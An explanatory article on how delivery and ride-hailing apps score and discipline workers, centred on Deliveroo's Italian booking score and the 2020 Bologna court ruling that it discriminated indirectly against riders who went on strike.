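# European gig-work cases and automated systems that judge people without asking why they acted

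## How apps came to score and discipline workers, 2015 to 2019

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms take orders for meals or car journeys through a smartphone app and pay a large pool of workers by the job to carry them out. Uber and Lyft built the model in the United States with drivers who used their own cars, and Deliveroo and Glovo built something similar in Europe with couriers on bicycles and scooters. Most of these workers rarely deal with a manager. Software offers them jobs and records how they respond, and on many platforms it also determines how much work they get next, or whether they can keep working. From 2020 on, courts and regulators in Italy, Spain and the Netherlands examined several of these systems, which recorded in detail what workers did but little or nothing about why.

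The term "algorithmic management" comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015). It means using software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers.

### What the app does in place of a supervisor

A supervisor in a courier depot draws up the rota, assigns jobs, notices who is slow, listens to complaints and occasionally dismisses someone. The platforms divided these tasks among several software systems.

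On many delivery apps, couriers reserve time slots some days ahead, and the platform limits how many can work in each. The busy evening slots go quickly, so booking early matters, and Deliveroo in Italy used a score to decide who could. Ride-hailing drivers mostly switch the app on when they want to work, but Uber used hourly pay guarantees to get them to work something close to shifts. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, report that these guarantees typically required a driver to accept 90% of requests, finish a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour.

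When a passenger ordered an Uber in 2015, the app sent the request to one driver, who had about 15 seconds to accept it. Drivers could not choose from a list of requests, and they did not see the destination or fare before accepting. They refused a request by letting the time run out. There is a decent argument for hiding the destination, since drivers who can see it may avoid whole neighbourhoods, but a driver can then spend 15 minutes reaching a passenger who wants to go half a mile.

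The software calculates a driver's acceptance rate by dividing the number of requests the driver accepted by the number received. A driver who accepts 45 of 50 requests has a rate of 90%. Uber required a rate of 80% or 90%, so under the stricter requirement a driver could refuse at most five of 50 requests. The acceptance rate is a score, meaning a number that software computes from a worker's recorded behaviour and that affects the worker's later access to work.

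Passengers also score drivers with star ratings. Rosenblat and Stark put the cut-off at around 4.6 out of 5, with some variation between cities. Uber normally averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips, so a one-star rating in place of a five-star one lowered the average by only 0.008. But some drivers got warnings or worse based on their last 25 or 50 trips. Over 25 trips, three one-star ratings and 22 five-star ratings average 4.52, which is below the cut-off. Drivers told Lee and colleagues that passengers also marked them down for traffic jams, GPS errors and surge prices, which the companies set and which rise with demand.

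Apps also flagged suspected fraud. Software searched the records for patterns that suggested cheating and could assign an account a probability of fraud. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber 2024) lists such scores among the automated processes at Uber and at Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Europe. The last step was deactivation, in which the platform closed or blocked the account and the worker could no longer get work through that app. Drivers who wanted to object wrote to customer support, where staff mostly sent template replies. Some drivers typed "escalate to manager" in their emails, hoping to reach someone with the power to act.

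The two American studies are good evidence of how the system worked and what it could do to a driver, but they don't show how often it did so. Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers. Rosenblat and Stark collected about 1,350 forum posts and other items over nine months and interviewed seven drivers. They warn that people who post on forums may hold stronger opinions than most. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) summarises a 2026 European survey by two EU agencies, Eurofound and the European Labour Authority. The survey found that 43% of 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries faced a mix of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. The agencies used a convenience sample, so the percentage cannot be generalised to all platform workers.

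### Ignoring a reason and withholding an explanation

A platform can ignore a worker's reason for acting, such as illness, a strike, or a passenger who never came. It can also withhold an explanation of why its system decided as it did, and it can do either without the other.

Suppose Marta, a courier, books a Saturday evening shift but stays in bed with a fever. On Sunday she gets a message saying that her score has dropped by four points because she missed the shift. The message fully explains the calculation, but nobody asked why she was absent, and she would have lost the same four points if she had gone to a concert.

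Suppose a customer accuses Jonas, a courier, of keeping a meal. Jonas writes to the company that he rang and nobody came to the door. An employee reads his message, phones the customer, checks the location data and decides against him. The company then sends Jonas one line saying it has closed his account for breach of its terms. Although the employee considered his reason, Jonas has no explanation for the decision, so he can't tell whether he lost the work because of this meal or something else, and he doesn't know what to contest.

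A more detailed breakdown of the score would not help with Marta's problem, and another form for giving his side would not help with Jonas's.

At Uber and Lyft, every refusal lowered a driver's acceptance rate in the same way, whatever the reason. Some women refused male passengers without a photo at night because they feared for their safety. Other drivers refused passengers whom colleagues had blacklisted online, and sometimes a glitch showed a request with only a few seconds left to answer. Drivers emailed the companies about such cases and often heard nothing back. One driver received, without explanation, a request from more than ten minutes away while three other cars seemed to be close to the passenger. The driver concluded that the system had made a mistake, and refused. The system may have been wrong, or the software may have weighed something other than distance, such as ratings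 or time online. A one-line explanation might have changed the driver's decision, but the refusal counted like any other.

Lee and colleagues did not observe serious problems from this rigidity. That deserves some weight, although 19 of the 21 drivers in their study worked part time and probably had less to lose than a courier who depends on the job for a living.

### Why a reason changes the judgement

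People who judge conduct normally want to know why it happened, and the answer can help the accused. *A Plea for Excuses* (Austin, 1961) separates justifications, which deny that the act was wrong, from excuses, which deny that the person was responsible for it.

A courier who stays off the app to join a strike offers a justification. She did it on purpose and believes she was right to. A courier who misses a shift because a car knocked him down on the way there offers an excuse. It would have been better if he had turned up, but it was not his fault that he didn't. Some cases could be either. A rider with a high fever might plead that he was unable to work, or that riding through traffic in that state would have been wrong. In *Excuses, Excuses*, Baron notes that people have found it difficult to agree on how justifications and excuses differ. She is clear that both free a person from blame,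 which diplomatic immunity, for example, does not.

Austin also noticed that people with a good excuse often object to how their action is described. If a driver waits ten minutes for a passenger who never comes and then presses "cancel", the log shows that the driver cancelled the trip. That is true in a way, but he could fairly object that the passenger called it off.

A record of a missed shift might hold only a courier number, a zone, a start time and the fact that the courier did not log in. The entry is the same whether the courier was on strike, had an accident, had a fever or went to a concert, so it contains neither a justification nor an excuse. If forty couriers miss the same evening, there was probably a strike, but somebody would have to look for that pattern across many entries.

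Platforms can argue that a score predicts who will turn up for future shifts rather than judging anyone's conduct, and that customers don't care whose fault a late delivery was. They can add that checking reasons costs money and encourages lying, while counting everyone's absences alike leaves no room for favouritism. These arguments have some merit, especially the one about cost, since a few managers in each city oversaw hundreds or thousands of drivers. They are weaker as a defence of ignoring reasons altogether, because reasons would improve the predictions. A courier who broke a wrist in March is more likely to turn up in June than one who keeps oversleeping. A courier who loses the good slots over a missed shift has also lost income because of something he did, which to him feels very much like a penalty.

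The law goes further for protected reasons, such as taking part in a strike or having a disability, and forbids penalising the person at all.

### The law that workers could use

Workers and their unions turned to discrimination law, data protection law and labour law.

The central text in discrimination law is the Council of the EU's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), which member states had to write into their national law. It covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on one of those grounds. Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people with a given disability, for example, at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

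A platform that closes a courier's account because he has epilepsy discriminates directly. A platform that lowers the score of everyone who cancels a shift at less than a day's notice formally treats all couriers alike, but the rule most disadvantages those whose illnesses flare up without warning. Whether the rule is lawful depends on its justification. The company might have to show, for instance, that an exception for people with a doctor's note would not have worked. The software's lack of information about a courier's illness is no defence, because the test is the rule's effect.

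The directive also shifts the burden of proof. The worker must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and national law may allow statistics as evidence. The company must then prove that it did not discriminate. This greatly helps workers when the company holds all the records. A union or other association with a legitimate interest can bring the case on a worker's behalf, with the worker's approval. The directive covers access to self-employment as well as to employment, but it does not list striking as a protected ground, so a striker needs a further argument to come under it.

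The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018 and protects anyone whose personal data a company handles, employee or not. Article 15 lets people find out whether a company processes their data and obtain a copy. If the company makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences. This is the nearest the two articles come to a right to an explanation. Custers and Heijne (2022) call access essential for exercising the other data protection rights. That seems right, because a driver who does not know that software closed their account can hardly object to the decision being automated.

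Article 22 of Regulation (EU) 2016/679 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

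That right to express a point of view is the closest Article 22 comes to making a company listen to a person's reasons, but it applies only when a decision is solely automated and falls under one of those two exceptions. Article 22 does not apply if a human really took the decision, so much depends on what counts as meaningful human intervention, an issue Uber and Ola drivers later litigated in Amsterdam.

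Both articles may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that companies will gain wider grounds for refusing access requests, for example when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. Workers would also find it harder to argue that a company did not need to automate a decision, since it would no longer be enough to show that a human could have made it. The member states' governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced that day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text had to wait for the European Parliament, which was still discussing the package in mid-November (White, *EU member states finalize Digital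 Omnibus negotiating stance*).

Labour law offers the most to the workers it covers. Employees generally have sick leave and protection against unfair dismissal. Their unions or elected representatives have collective information rights, which oblige the employer to inform them about matters that affect the workforce, and sometimes that includes the software that manages it. Almost all of this depends on employment status, that is, on whether the worker counts in law as an employee. (The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 later gave some rights over automated systems to self-employed platform workers too.)

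### Why the platforms insisted on self-employment

Uber called its drivers "driver-partners", and its British contract treated them as customers of its software. The reasons were mostly financial. When Uber sold shares to the public in 2019, its prospectus warned investors: "Our business would be adversely affected if Drivers were classified as employees". Fortune (2019) put the number of drivers at stake at 3.9 million. Uber could hardly afford the change, since it had an accumulated deficit of $7.9 billion at the end of 2018, according to Gizmodo. *Lyft's IPO warns about misclassification risks and local regulations*, by the American law firm Fisher Phillips, lists the potential costs of employee status as liability under wage and hour law, unpaid taxes and claims for employee benefits. European employers face comparable costs. Employment status also determined which new laws mattered to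 Uber. Its spokesman would not comment to Fortune on a new EU directive on working conditions, because the directive excluded the genuinely self-employed and Uber counted its drivers among them.

The platforms also argued, more convincingly, that workers liked choosing their own hours. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, 85% of drivers agreed that flexibility was a major motive for driving. But scoring workers fit badly with their independence. Ron, a driver in New Jersey and New York whom Rosenblat and Stark interviewed, pointed out that Uber told drivers it was their choice whether to take a trip, and asked, "how can they penalize us for that?"

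Self-employed status probably also shaped what platforms recorded. An employer has to find out why someone was absent, because sick leave, a strike and oversleeping have different legal consequences. If couriers were independent businesses, as the platforms maintained, the platforms had no such duty and could record only the absence. Couriers could still challenge the resulting scores under the GDPR, and under discrimination law if the reason for the absence was protected. To use most labour law protections, they first had to persuade a court that they were employees despite what their contracts said.

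## Deliveroo's booking score in Italy, 2017 to 2020

Deliveroo, a London company, began delivering restaurant meals in Italy in 2015 and by mid-2019 had about 8,000 couriers there, whom it calls riders. It treated them as self-employed and set no fixed hours. Riders booked sessions through a system that let those with the best attendance records choose first. The software recorded whether a rider turned up for a booked session but, with two narrow exceptions, took no account of why a rider stayed away.

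Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from a lawsuit. In December 2019, three Bologna unions belonging to the CGIL, a national trade union confederation, sued Deliveroo. On 31 December 2020, Bologna's court of first instance, the Tribunale di Bologna, ruled that the system discriminated indirectly against riders who went on strike. The judge, Chiara Zompì, worked out how the system operated from Deliveroo's standard contract, its web pages for riders, and witnesses from both sides, who agreed about most of the facts. Deliveroo also described the system to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, which published the answers in *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). The company never disclosed the formula, so a few steps in the calculation remain uncertain.

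### The Monday calendar

Each Monday Deliveroo opened a calendar in its app where riders could book sessions for the following week. A session was a block of time in one delivery zone, which might cover a whole town or part of a large city. Riders who booked a session could log in for it and receive delivery offers. Places were limited, so riders who booked late could choose only from the sessions that were left.

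Deliveroo admitted the 15% of riders with the best statistics to the booking system at 11:00, the next 25% at 15:00 and everyone else at 17:00. It froze the statistics every Sunday and sent each rider a notification with the next day's entry time.

Each band held a fixed share of the workforce, so no set score guaranteed a place in it. Out of 200 riders, 30 would have entered at 11:00, 50 at 15:00 and 120 at 17:00, even if all 200 had attended every session they booked. A rider could also drop a band without doing anything differently, because colleagues had improved.

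### The two indices

Deliveroo calculated two figures for each rider, reliability and participation at peaks.

Reliability was the percentage of booked sessions that the rider had joined by logging in within 15 minutes of the start. The app used satellite positioning to check that the rider was inside the zone before allowing a login, so a rider who was ill at home outside the zone could not log in to protect the score.

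The index measured logins rather than work. According to Deliveroo's lawyers, a rider who was online for a single second had attended the session. A rider who had a puncture on the way and logged in 16 minutes late could still deliver meals for the rest of the session, but Deliveroo counted the session as missed.

Participation at peaks was the number of times a rider had been available when most people order dinner. The court gave the hours as 20:00 to 22:00 from Friday to Sunday, but Deliveroo gave them as 19:00 to 21:00 in its defence before the Garante. The same hours as Deliveroo's appear in *What are statistics*, its help page for British riders on the same booking system, so the lawyers may have copied them from a British document. A missed session on a Saturday evening could lower both indices.

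According to Deliveroo, its score did not count refused orders or customer ratings, which other platforms do score. A rider who refused an order lost the fee for it but kept the same percentage, whereas refusing a trip at Uber lowered a driver's acceptance rate. Customers could rate a delivery, but Deliveroo attached the rating to the order and not to the rider.

Riders could look up their own statistics in the app, so they knew what Deliveroo measured and when they could book. But they did not know how the company combined the two figures into one ranking.

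### Cancelling with less than a day's notice

The unions alleged that cancelling a session less than 24 hours before it began lowered a rider's statistics. Deliveroo maintained that riders could cancel up to the last moment without any effect. Its general manager in Italy, Sarzana (2019), had written in *Assicurare flessibilità e sicurezza nel rapporto di lavoro con i riders* that riders who changed their minds about a session only had to cancel it and stay offline, and that there were no consequences.

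Deliveroo's own web pages for riders were less reassuring. On one of them the company told riders that cancelled sessions did not affect reliability, but that if they cancelled with under 24 hours' notice, the day would count among the 14 worked days used for the statistics. On another it warned that this might lower their statistics. (In Britain Deliveroo simply kept a third statistic, the percentage of sessions that a rider cancelled late.)

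Adding a day to the count could hurt a rider, probably because the statistics covered only the last 14 counted days, so each new day pushed out an old one. A day on which the rider cancelled late had no attended sessions and could replace a day with several.

Suppose a rider's last 14 counted days contain 21 booked sessions, of which he attended 18, so his reliability is 86%. He then cancels his Saturday session on Saturday morning and his Sunday session on Sunday morning. Neither counts as missed, but both days enter the 14-day window with no sessions and push out the two oldest days, on which he attended all five of his sessions. His reliability is now 13 out of 16, or 81%. It has fallen even though Deliveroo could truthfully tell him that a cancelled session did not count against it.

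Those figures match the testimony of Antonio Prisco, a rider whom the unions called as a witness. He had cancelled some weekend sessions late in July, and his reliability had dropped from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second band to the third. His testimony doesn't establish how the software calculated that drop. If Deliveroo had counted one late cancellation as a missed session, a rider's reliability could also have fallen from 86% (18 out of 21) to 81% (17 out of 21).

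Martino Madelli, Deliveroo's only witness, first testified that late cancellation made no difference to reliability. He then accepted that the day of a late cancellation was included in the 14-day count, and finally that late cancellation could affect participation at peaks, though in his view not often. The judge concluded that late cancellation could damage a rider's statistics, through peak participation if not through reliability. She could not determine more because Deliveroo had not shown how the algorithm worked.

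### What a lower band cost

Prisco had been in all three bands and gave the court an estimate of how many hours he could book in each.

| Calendar opened | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could book for the week |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | best 15% | up to 40 |
| 15:00 | next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | remaining 60% | one or two, sometimes none |

These numbers come from the experience of one witness, who testified for the unions. Hours probably varied a good deal between cities and seasons, and the order does not include Deliveroo's booking data, which could have confirmed or refuted his estimate. There is much stronger evidence that riders in the first band had more sessions to choose from. Madelli agreed that they did, and Deliveroo advertised this on its website as an advantage of belonging to a priority group.

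The following example is only illustrative, since nobody outside Deliveroo knows the formula, and it ignores the second index. Suppose Giulia booked 20 sessions in the period that counts and missed one because she overslept. Her reliability would be 95%. If she had also missed two sessions because of a strike, she would have attended 17 out of 20, and her reliability would be 85%. It would be the same if she had missed those two by oversleeping.

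Suppose 95% was enough for the first band and 85% is enough only for the second, which is compatible with Prisco's position at 86%. The strike takes place on Saturday the 1st. Deliveroo freezes the statistics on Sunday, and on Monday the 3rd Giulia gets access to the calendar at 15:00 instead of 11:00, after the top 15% have taken the sessions they want. She books sessions that day for the week beginning on the 10th, so she starts to feel the effect nine days after the strike.

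How much Giulia loses depends on how much she rides. Sarzana reported that riders in Italy worked 13 hours a week on average and earned €12 an hour. If Giulia is an average rider, she can probably still find 13 hours in the second band, though not necessarily on the evenings she wants. If she depends on the job and had been riding 40 hours, Prisco's estimates would leave her 23 to 27 hours short, or roughly €280 to €320 a week. Missing two one-hour sessions on the day of the strike would have cost her €24 in pay. An average rider would lose more by falling from the second band to the third, where her weekly income could shrink from €156 to €12 or €24.

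It is less clear how long this would last. In its defence before the Garante, Deliveroo described the window as the previous 14 days, so Saturday's absence would count at only two Monday bookings. But the company's web pages refer to 14 worked days, and the British help page to 14 "active days", meaning days on which a rider attended, missed or changed a session. A rider who is active four days a week needs three and a half weeks to replace them, so the absence would count at about four bookings. A rider stuck in the third band with one session a week would need more than three months.

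The index for participation at peaks may have made it even harder to climb back. Riders had to work weekend evenings to improve it, but those who entered at 17:00 could choose only from the evenings left after 40% of their colleagues had booked. Prisco said he could always find something in the second band, at least on a Saturday or Sunday evening, but sometimes couldn't book anything in the third.

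Deliveroo's answer to much of this was that riders did not have to book, because they could also use "free log-in", opening the app and starting work without a reservation. This defence depended on free log-in offering a comparable amount of work, but it was possible only when a session in the zone still had room. Prisco testified that he had never managed it. Madelli thought that some places should always be left over, although he conceded that bookings could fill certain time slots completely. In June 2020 Deliveroo told the Garante that it had zones elsewhere that ran entirely on free log-in, but none in Italy at the time. The judge found that free log-in was probably a marginal alternative, at least in some places.

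### Strikes and the origin of the score

The unions alleged that Deliveroo introduced priority booking in 2017 and 2018, when self-organised riders were holding their first strikes, and suggested that the company wanted a way to discourage them. The judge recorded these claims but made no finding on them.

Some evidence suggests that the booking system had a more ordinary commercial origin. Deliveroo told the Garante that its British parent company had designed the system as part of its business model and exported it to individual countries, and British riders faced the same three entry times on Mondays. The parent company could still have timed the Italian launch with strikes in mind, but showing this would require evidence such as internal emails, which the unions do not seem to have had. Even without strikes, a company with unpredictable riders has a commercial interest in rewarding those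 who turn up on Saturday night.

The score seems to have made strikes harder to organise, whether or not Deliveroo intended this. Silvia Simoncini, an official of one of the three unions, testified that whenever her union proposed a strike, riders objected that they would lose that day's pay and a good deal of future work. Riders had told her the same about sessions missed through illness. Her testimony was second-hand and her union was a party to the case, but the objection fits how the system worked.

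Setting the bands as shares of riders probably made the problem worse. If every rider in a ranking had missed the same two sessions, the order would have changed little, and more or less the same people would have entered at 11:00 the next week. If only one in ten had stayed away, the rest would have moved up past them. Riders therefore lost most under the score when they joined a strike that few others joined, and they could not know for certain beforehand how many others would.

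### "Frank" was a different algorithm

Many accounts of the case call the booking score "Frank". Fava (2021), in *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo utilizzato*, describes Frank as the algorithm Deliveroo used to schedule riders' sessions. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, a case note on a University of Modena and Reggio Emilia website, is subtitled "Frank is a discriminatory algorithm". The unions used the name too. VareseNews (2021) quoted Tania Scacchetti, a national secretary of the CGIL, who welcomed the ruling as the first in Europe to establish that Frank "is blind".

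Deliveroo told the court that the unions had the wrong algorithm. It argued that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics. Evidence from outside the lawsuit gives this good support. Silicon Republic's *Food for thought* (2017) reported that when Deliveroo presented Frank in August 2017, it described software that distributed orders efficiently and had cut delivery times by 20%. Deliveroo's *How are orders assigned?*, a help page for Italian riders, describes Frank as the algorithm that decides which rider to offer an order to. Frank predicts how long each order will take from factors such as the dish, the distance between restaurant and customer and the number of riders online. The page does not list reliability among these factors, but it gives only examples.

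The booking score affected whether a rider could get a place on Saturday evening, and Frank then assigned orders among the riders who were logged in. The Garante also treated the two systems as separate. The judge adopted the unions' word "blindness", but applied it to the program that calculated the statistics, and did not use the name Frank in her own findings.

The mix-up makes the ruling look wider than it was, because Zompì did not decide whether Deliveroo assigned orders fairly. On 2 November 2020, less than four weeks before the final hearing, Deliveroo stopped using the statistics to decide who could book first. It did not announce that it had stopped using Frank, and the Garante assumed that Frank was still running.

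## The Bologna ruling of December 2020

In its closing brief of 10 November 2020, Deliveroo told the Tribunale di Bologna that riders' statistics had stopped affecting booking times eight days earlier, and it asked the judge, Chiara Zompì, to declare that the parties had nothing left to argue about. She refused because the unions also wanted damages and a declaration that the system had discriminated, and the company still denied having done anything wrong. The change only meant that she could no longer order Deliveroo to stop the practice.

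In her order of 31 December, the judge held that a company may not ignore a worker's reason for missing a shift when it reduces their access to later shifts, at least when the law protects that reason. She first had to decide whether discrimination law covered riders on strike, which was not obvious, and whether the case could proceed when no individual rider had sued.

### Riders, strikers and unions

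The platforms' usual defence, that riders are self-employed, failed here. An Italian law of 2019 extends the discrimination rules for employees to self-employed people who deliver goods in towns for a platform, and it expressly covers access to the platform. Legislative Decree 216/2003 and the EU directive of 2000 that it implements already covered access to self-employed work. Zompì also thought that employment law as a whole applied to riders, because the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, had ruled in January 2020 that it protects people whose work a client organises. But her decision didn't depend on this, and she called further discussion of employment status superfluous.

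Strikes were a harder case, because neither the decree nor the directive lists them. The decree does list "personal beliefs" alongside religion, and Zompì relied on another Cassation ruling of 2020 to interpret the term. That ruling held that personal beliefs must cover more than convictions resembling a religion, because otherwise lawmakers would have had no reason to list them separately. On that reading, a worker who joins a union puts a belief into practice, and the law also protects taking part in the union's activities.

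Describing a rider who strikes over low delivery fees as expressing personal beliefs is slightly strained, but the interpretation has held up. In July 2021 the Court of Cassation's joint sections confirmed that exercising union rights counts as expressing personal beliefs. The Tribunale di Palermo (2023) later relied on that ruling in a case about Glovo.

Under the EU directive, a union needs the worker's approval to sue. The Italian decree goes further and lets representative organisations sue in their own name when discrimination affects a group whose members nobody can directly identify. Deliveroo objected that the three unions had not shown that any rider belonged to them. Zompì held that they did not have to, because their statutes committed them to fighting discrimination. The group consisted of all riders who had joined a strike or intended to, including those who wanted to strike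 and decided against it.

### What the unions had to prove

For indirect discrimination, the decree requires only that a neutral rule *can* put the protected group at a particular disadvantage. Zompì also cited two judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU, *Feryn* (2008), about an employer's statements that it would not hire Moroccan workers, and *Accept* (2013), about sexual orientation. The EU court held in both that discrimination does not require an identifiable victim. Those cases concerned direct discrimination, so she was extending their reasoning a little, but the wording of the decree supports her reading.

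The unions had to present facts from which the judge could presume discrimination, and the main ones were undisputed. Because of how the score and booking times worked, a striker who missed a booked session risked losing future work. Simoncini testified that riders gave this risk as a reason not to strike, which supported the inference of discrimination.

Antonio Prisco, the unions' rider witness, did some of the groundwork. For months he kept a notebook of waiting times, scores and penalties, along with screenshots and messages from other riders, according to *Controvento* (2026), a handbook by NIdiL CGIL, one of the three unions. He died in April 2021, less than four months after the ruling.

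Deliveroo could have answered by disclosing its formula but never did. Zompì held that the company had to prove how the calculation worked because it had access to the evidence. This mattered most for late cancellations, the only important fact in dispute. In *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), the labour law professor Marzia Barbera places this in a longer line of cases. She explains that the Court of Justice has given evidential weight to opaque decision-making since *Danfoss* in 1989, and that in *Meister* (2012) it held that a defendant's refusal to give information must not defeat the purpose of discrimination law.

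The system would have been unlawful even if Deliveroo had published the whole formula, because it would still have penalized riders who went on strike. Withholding the formula made the company's position worse.

### Three ways to avoid the penalty

Deliveroo argued that sick or striking riders could easily protect their statistics by logging in and then refusing every order. But the app accepted logins only from inside the booked zone, so a striker would still have had to turn up at the workplace, which Zompì thought incompatible with a right to withhold one's labour entirely. The suggestion made even less sense for a rider with a fever or a sick child at home.

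Riders could also cancel more than 24 hours ahead. Zompì accepted that this would have protected their scores, but it would also have told Deliveroo whom to replace and when, and a strike achieves little if it doesn't inconvenience the employer. Italian courts had long accepted strikes without notice, the Constitutional Court as early as 1962. Early cancellation would rarely have helped riders who fell ill, since people seldom know a day ahead that they will be ill.

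Deliveroo's third argument was that riders did not have to book, because they could use free log-in. Zompì found that free log-in was probably marginal in some places, and held that a second way to get work did not make the booking system lawful. She added that Deliveroo could hardly play down the booking system as optional while advertising the privileges of its priority group.

The first two arguments have the same weakness. Both rely on the worker behaving in a way the software will record as harmless, and neither gives the worker a way to say what actually happened.

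### The two exceptions

The most damaging evidence came from Deliveroo's own witness, Martino Madelli. He testified that the company considered the reason for a missed session in only two situations. One was an accident during consecutive shifts, if evidence showed that it had prevented the rider from continuing. The other was a technical failure that brought the site down. In both, staff could use a special program to simulate attendance at the missed session or remove it from the calculation, so the rider kept the earlier statistics. Deliveroo's internal procedures listed both cases, and Madelli said that no others could be considered.

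This correction would have raised a striker's reliability score. Giulia, the imaginary rider from the account of the booking score, had a reliability of 85% after missing three of 20 sessions, one because she overslept and two because she was on strike. If Deliveroo had counted her as having attended the two strike sessions, her reliability would have been 95% (19 out of 20). If it had removed those sessions from the calculation, it would have been 94% (17 out of 18). Either way, only the oversleeping would have lowered her reliability.

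Until then, both sides had argued as if the software could not take riders' reasons into account. The unions called it blind, while Deliveroo preferred a word meaning "unaware". Deliveroo acknowledged that the platform did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider stayed away. Madelli's testimony undermined the idea that this was a technical limit. Zompì concluded that the company could consider reasons when it wanted to, and that not doing so in every other case was a deliberate choice.

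That conclusion seems right but narrow. The exceptions show that Deliveroo could correct a score and had decided which reasons deserved it. They don't show that anyone at the company set out to punish strikers, and they show little about how much work other exceptions would have taken. A software crash affects everyone and appears in the company's own logs, and the company would probably hear about an accident during a shift anyway. Checking illnesses across thousands of riders would have taken more work. Deliveroo might have used that difference in its defence, but it argued from principle instead.

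### A rule without a justification

Zompì classified the system as indirect discrimination because, in her view, it treated workers who missed a session for a trivial reason the same as workers on strike, though their situations differed. This classification allowed the company to try to justify the rule.

Deliveroo argued that its aim was legitimate because riders were self-employed, and that its means were appropriate because the system disregarded their reasons, as suits a relationship between independent businesses. Zompì dismissed these arguments as assertions without evidence. Barbera criticises the logic more sharply. Whether riders are self-employed helps decide whether the law covers them, and it did. She writes that defending a neutral rule on the ground that it disregards reasons more or less amounts to saying that it cannot discriminate because it looks neutral.

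The company's better argument was that the system benefited riders as a whole, because others could take the sessions that a colleague had cancelled. Zompì objected that a rider who cancelled late or failed to appear had no way to justify it with proven, legally relevant reasons. She named the right to strike as the first of these, though not the only one. She did not question the legitimacy of the booking system itself or of the incentive to cancel unwanted sessions early.

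Under the ruling, a platform can still rank riders by attendance, let the most reliable book first and count oversleeping against them. It can presumably also ask for proof of a strike or an illness, but Zompì did not say what would count as proof or who at the company should assess it.

The order is also firmer on strikes than on anything else. Zompì wrote that the same considerations applied to illness, disability and caring for a sick child, and she condemned the booking conditions as a whole in the final declaration. But she identified the disadvantaged group as riders who take part in strikes. The decree's list includes disability but not a bout of flu or a child's fever, and she did not explain how those would come under it. A platform that corrected its scores for strikes and disabilities but not for ordinary illness could argue, with some basis, that it had complied.

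### The remedy

Deliveroo had to publish the order on its website and in its platform's FAQ, and pay for an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. The unions had asked for publication in five national newspapers and a notice to every registered rider.

Deliveroo also had to pay €50,000 in damages plus interest, and €7,254 in legal costs. Zompì awarded the damages as a single sum to the three unions together, though they were sometimes reported as going to each rider. She reasoned that a practice that discourages strikes also weakens the organisations that call them. She based the amount on how widespread, systematic and public the practice had been, and noted that EU law does not accept a merely symbolic penalty.

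The €50,000 award comes to a little over €6 for each of the roughly 8,000 riders in Italy. That is less than their average hourly earnings, so the money alone would hardly deter a company that gained much from the system. Riders who had lost Saturday evening shifts received none of the award.

### No named victim and an abandoned system

A Deliveroo spokesperson played down the ruling, saying it concerned a "historic optional booking model" that the company no longer used in Italy or elsewhere, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*.

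Fava, an employment lawyer, criticised the ruling in more detail. He argued that the unions had complained of merely potential conduct, that no rider had objected while the system was running, and that Zompì had not identified any actual case of discrimination. He also noted that the system predated a new collective agreement with specific rules on discrimination and ranking, and concluded that the ruling did not affect Deliveroo's business model.

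Fava is right that the evidence did not identify a victim. Prisco fell from the second band to the third, but the order does not record why he had cancelled, and nobody testified to having dropped a band because of a strike. The lack of an identified victim still fails as a legal objection, given the wording of the decree and the European case law.

There is also a practical reason not to require an identified victim. If a score deters riders from striking, they go to work and keep their scores, so the harm does not appear in the statistics. Any effect on riders who did strike would appear in Deliveroo's records. For any known strike day, the company could have checked whether riders who stayed away had kept their bands, and told the court if they had. The order mentions no such figures. Still, the case does not show how many riders lost work or how much they lost, so it would be a mistake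 to cite it as a measurement of harm.

The complaint about the abandoned system is weaker. Deliveroo gave up priority booking more than ten months after the unions sued, without conceding anything. If that had ended the case, a company could run a contested system until judgment was near, then withdraw it and avoid a ruling. The order did not enable any rider to book an extra hour on 1 January 2021, but other platforms still ranked couriers in similar ways, and Glovo was defending its own score in Palermo almost three years later.

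The collective agreement only weakly supports Fava's position. Assodelivery, the platforms' association, signed it with the union UGL Rider on 15 September 2020, while a government-sponsored negotiation with other unions was under way. The CGIL unions challenged it in a separate lawsuit before the Tribunale di Bologna (2021). According to NIdiL CGIL, judges in Florence in 2021 and in Bologna in 2023 found that Deliveroo had violated union rights in connection with this agreement. Its ranking rules may have been good, but the case decided in December 2020 concerned the years before they existed.

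### Direct or indirect discrimination

Barbera criticises the ruling from the other side, arguing that Zompì's own findings pointed towards direct discrimination, for which the law allows no such justification. In her view, if Deliveroo could have considered why riders missed shifts and deliberately chose not to, it disadvantaged strikers through a rule that only appeared neutral.

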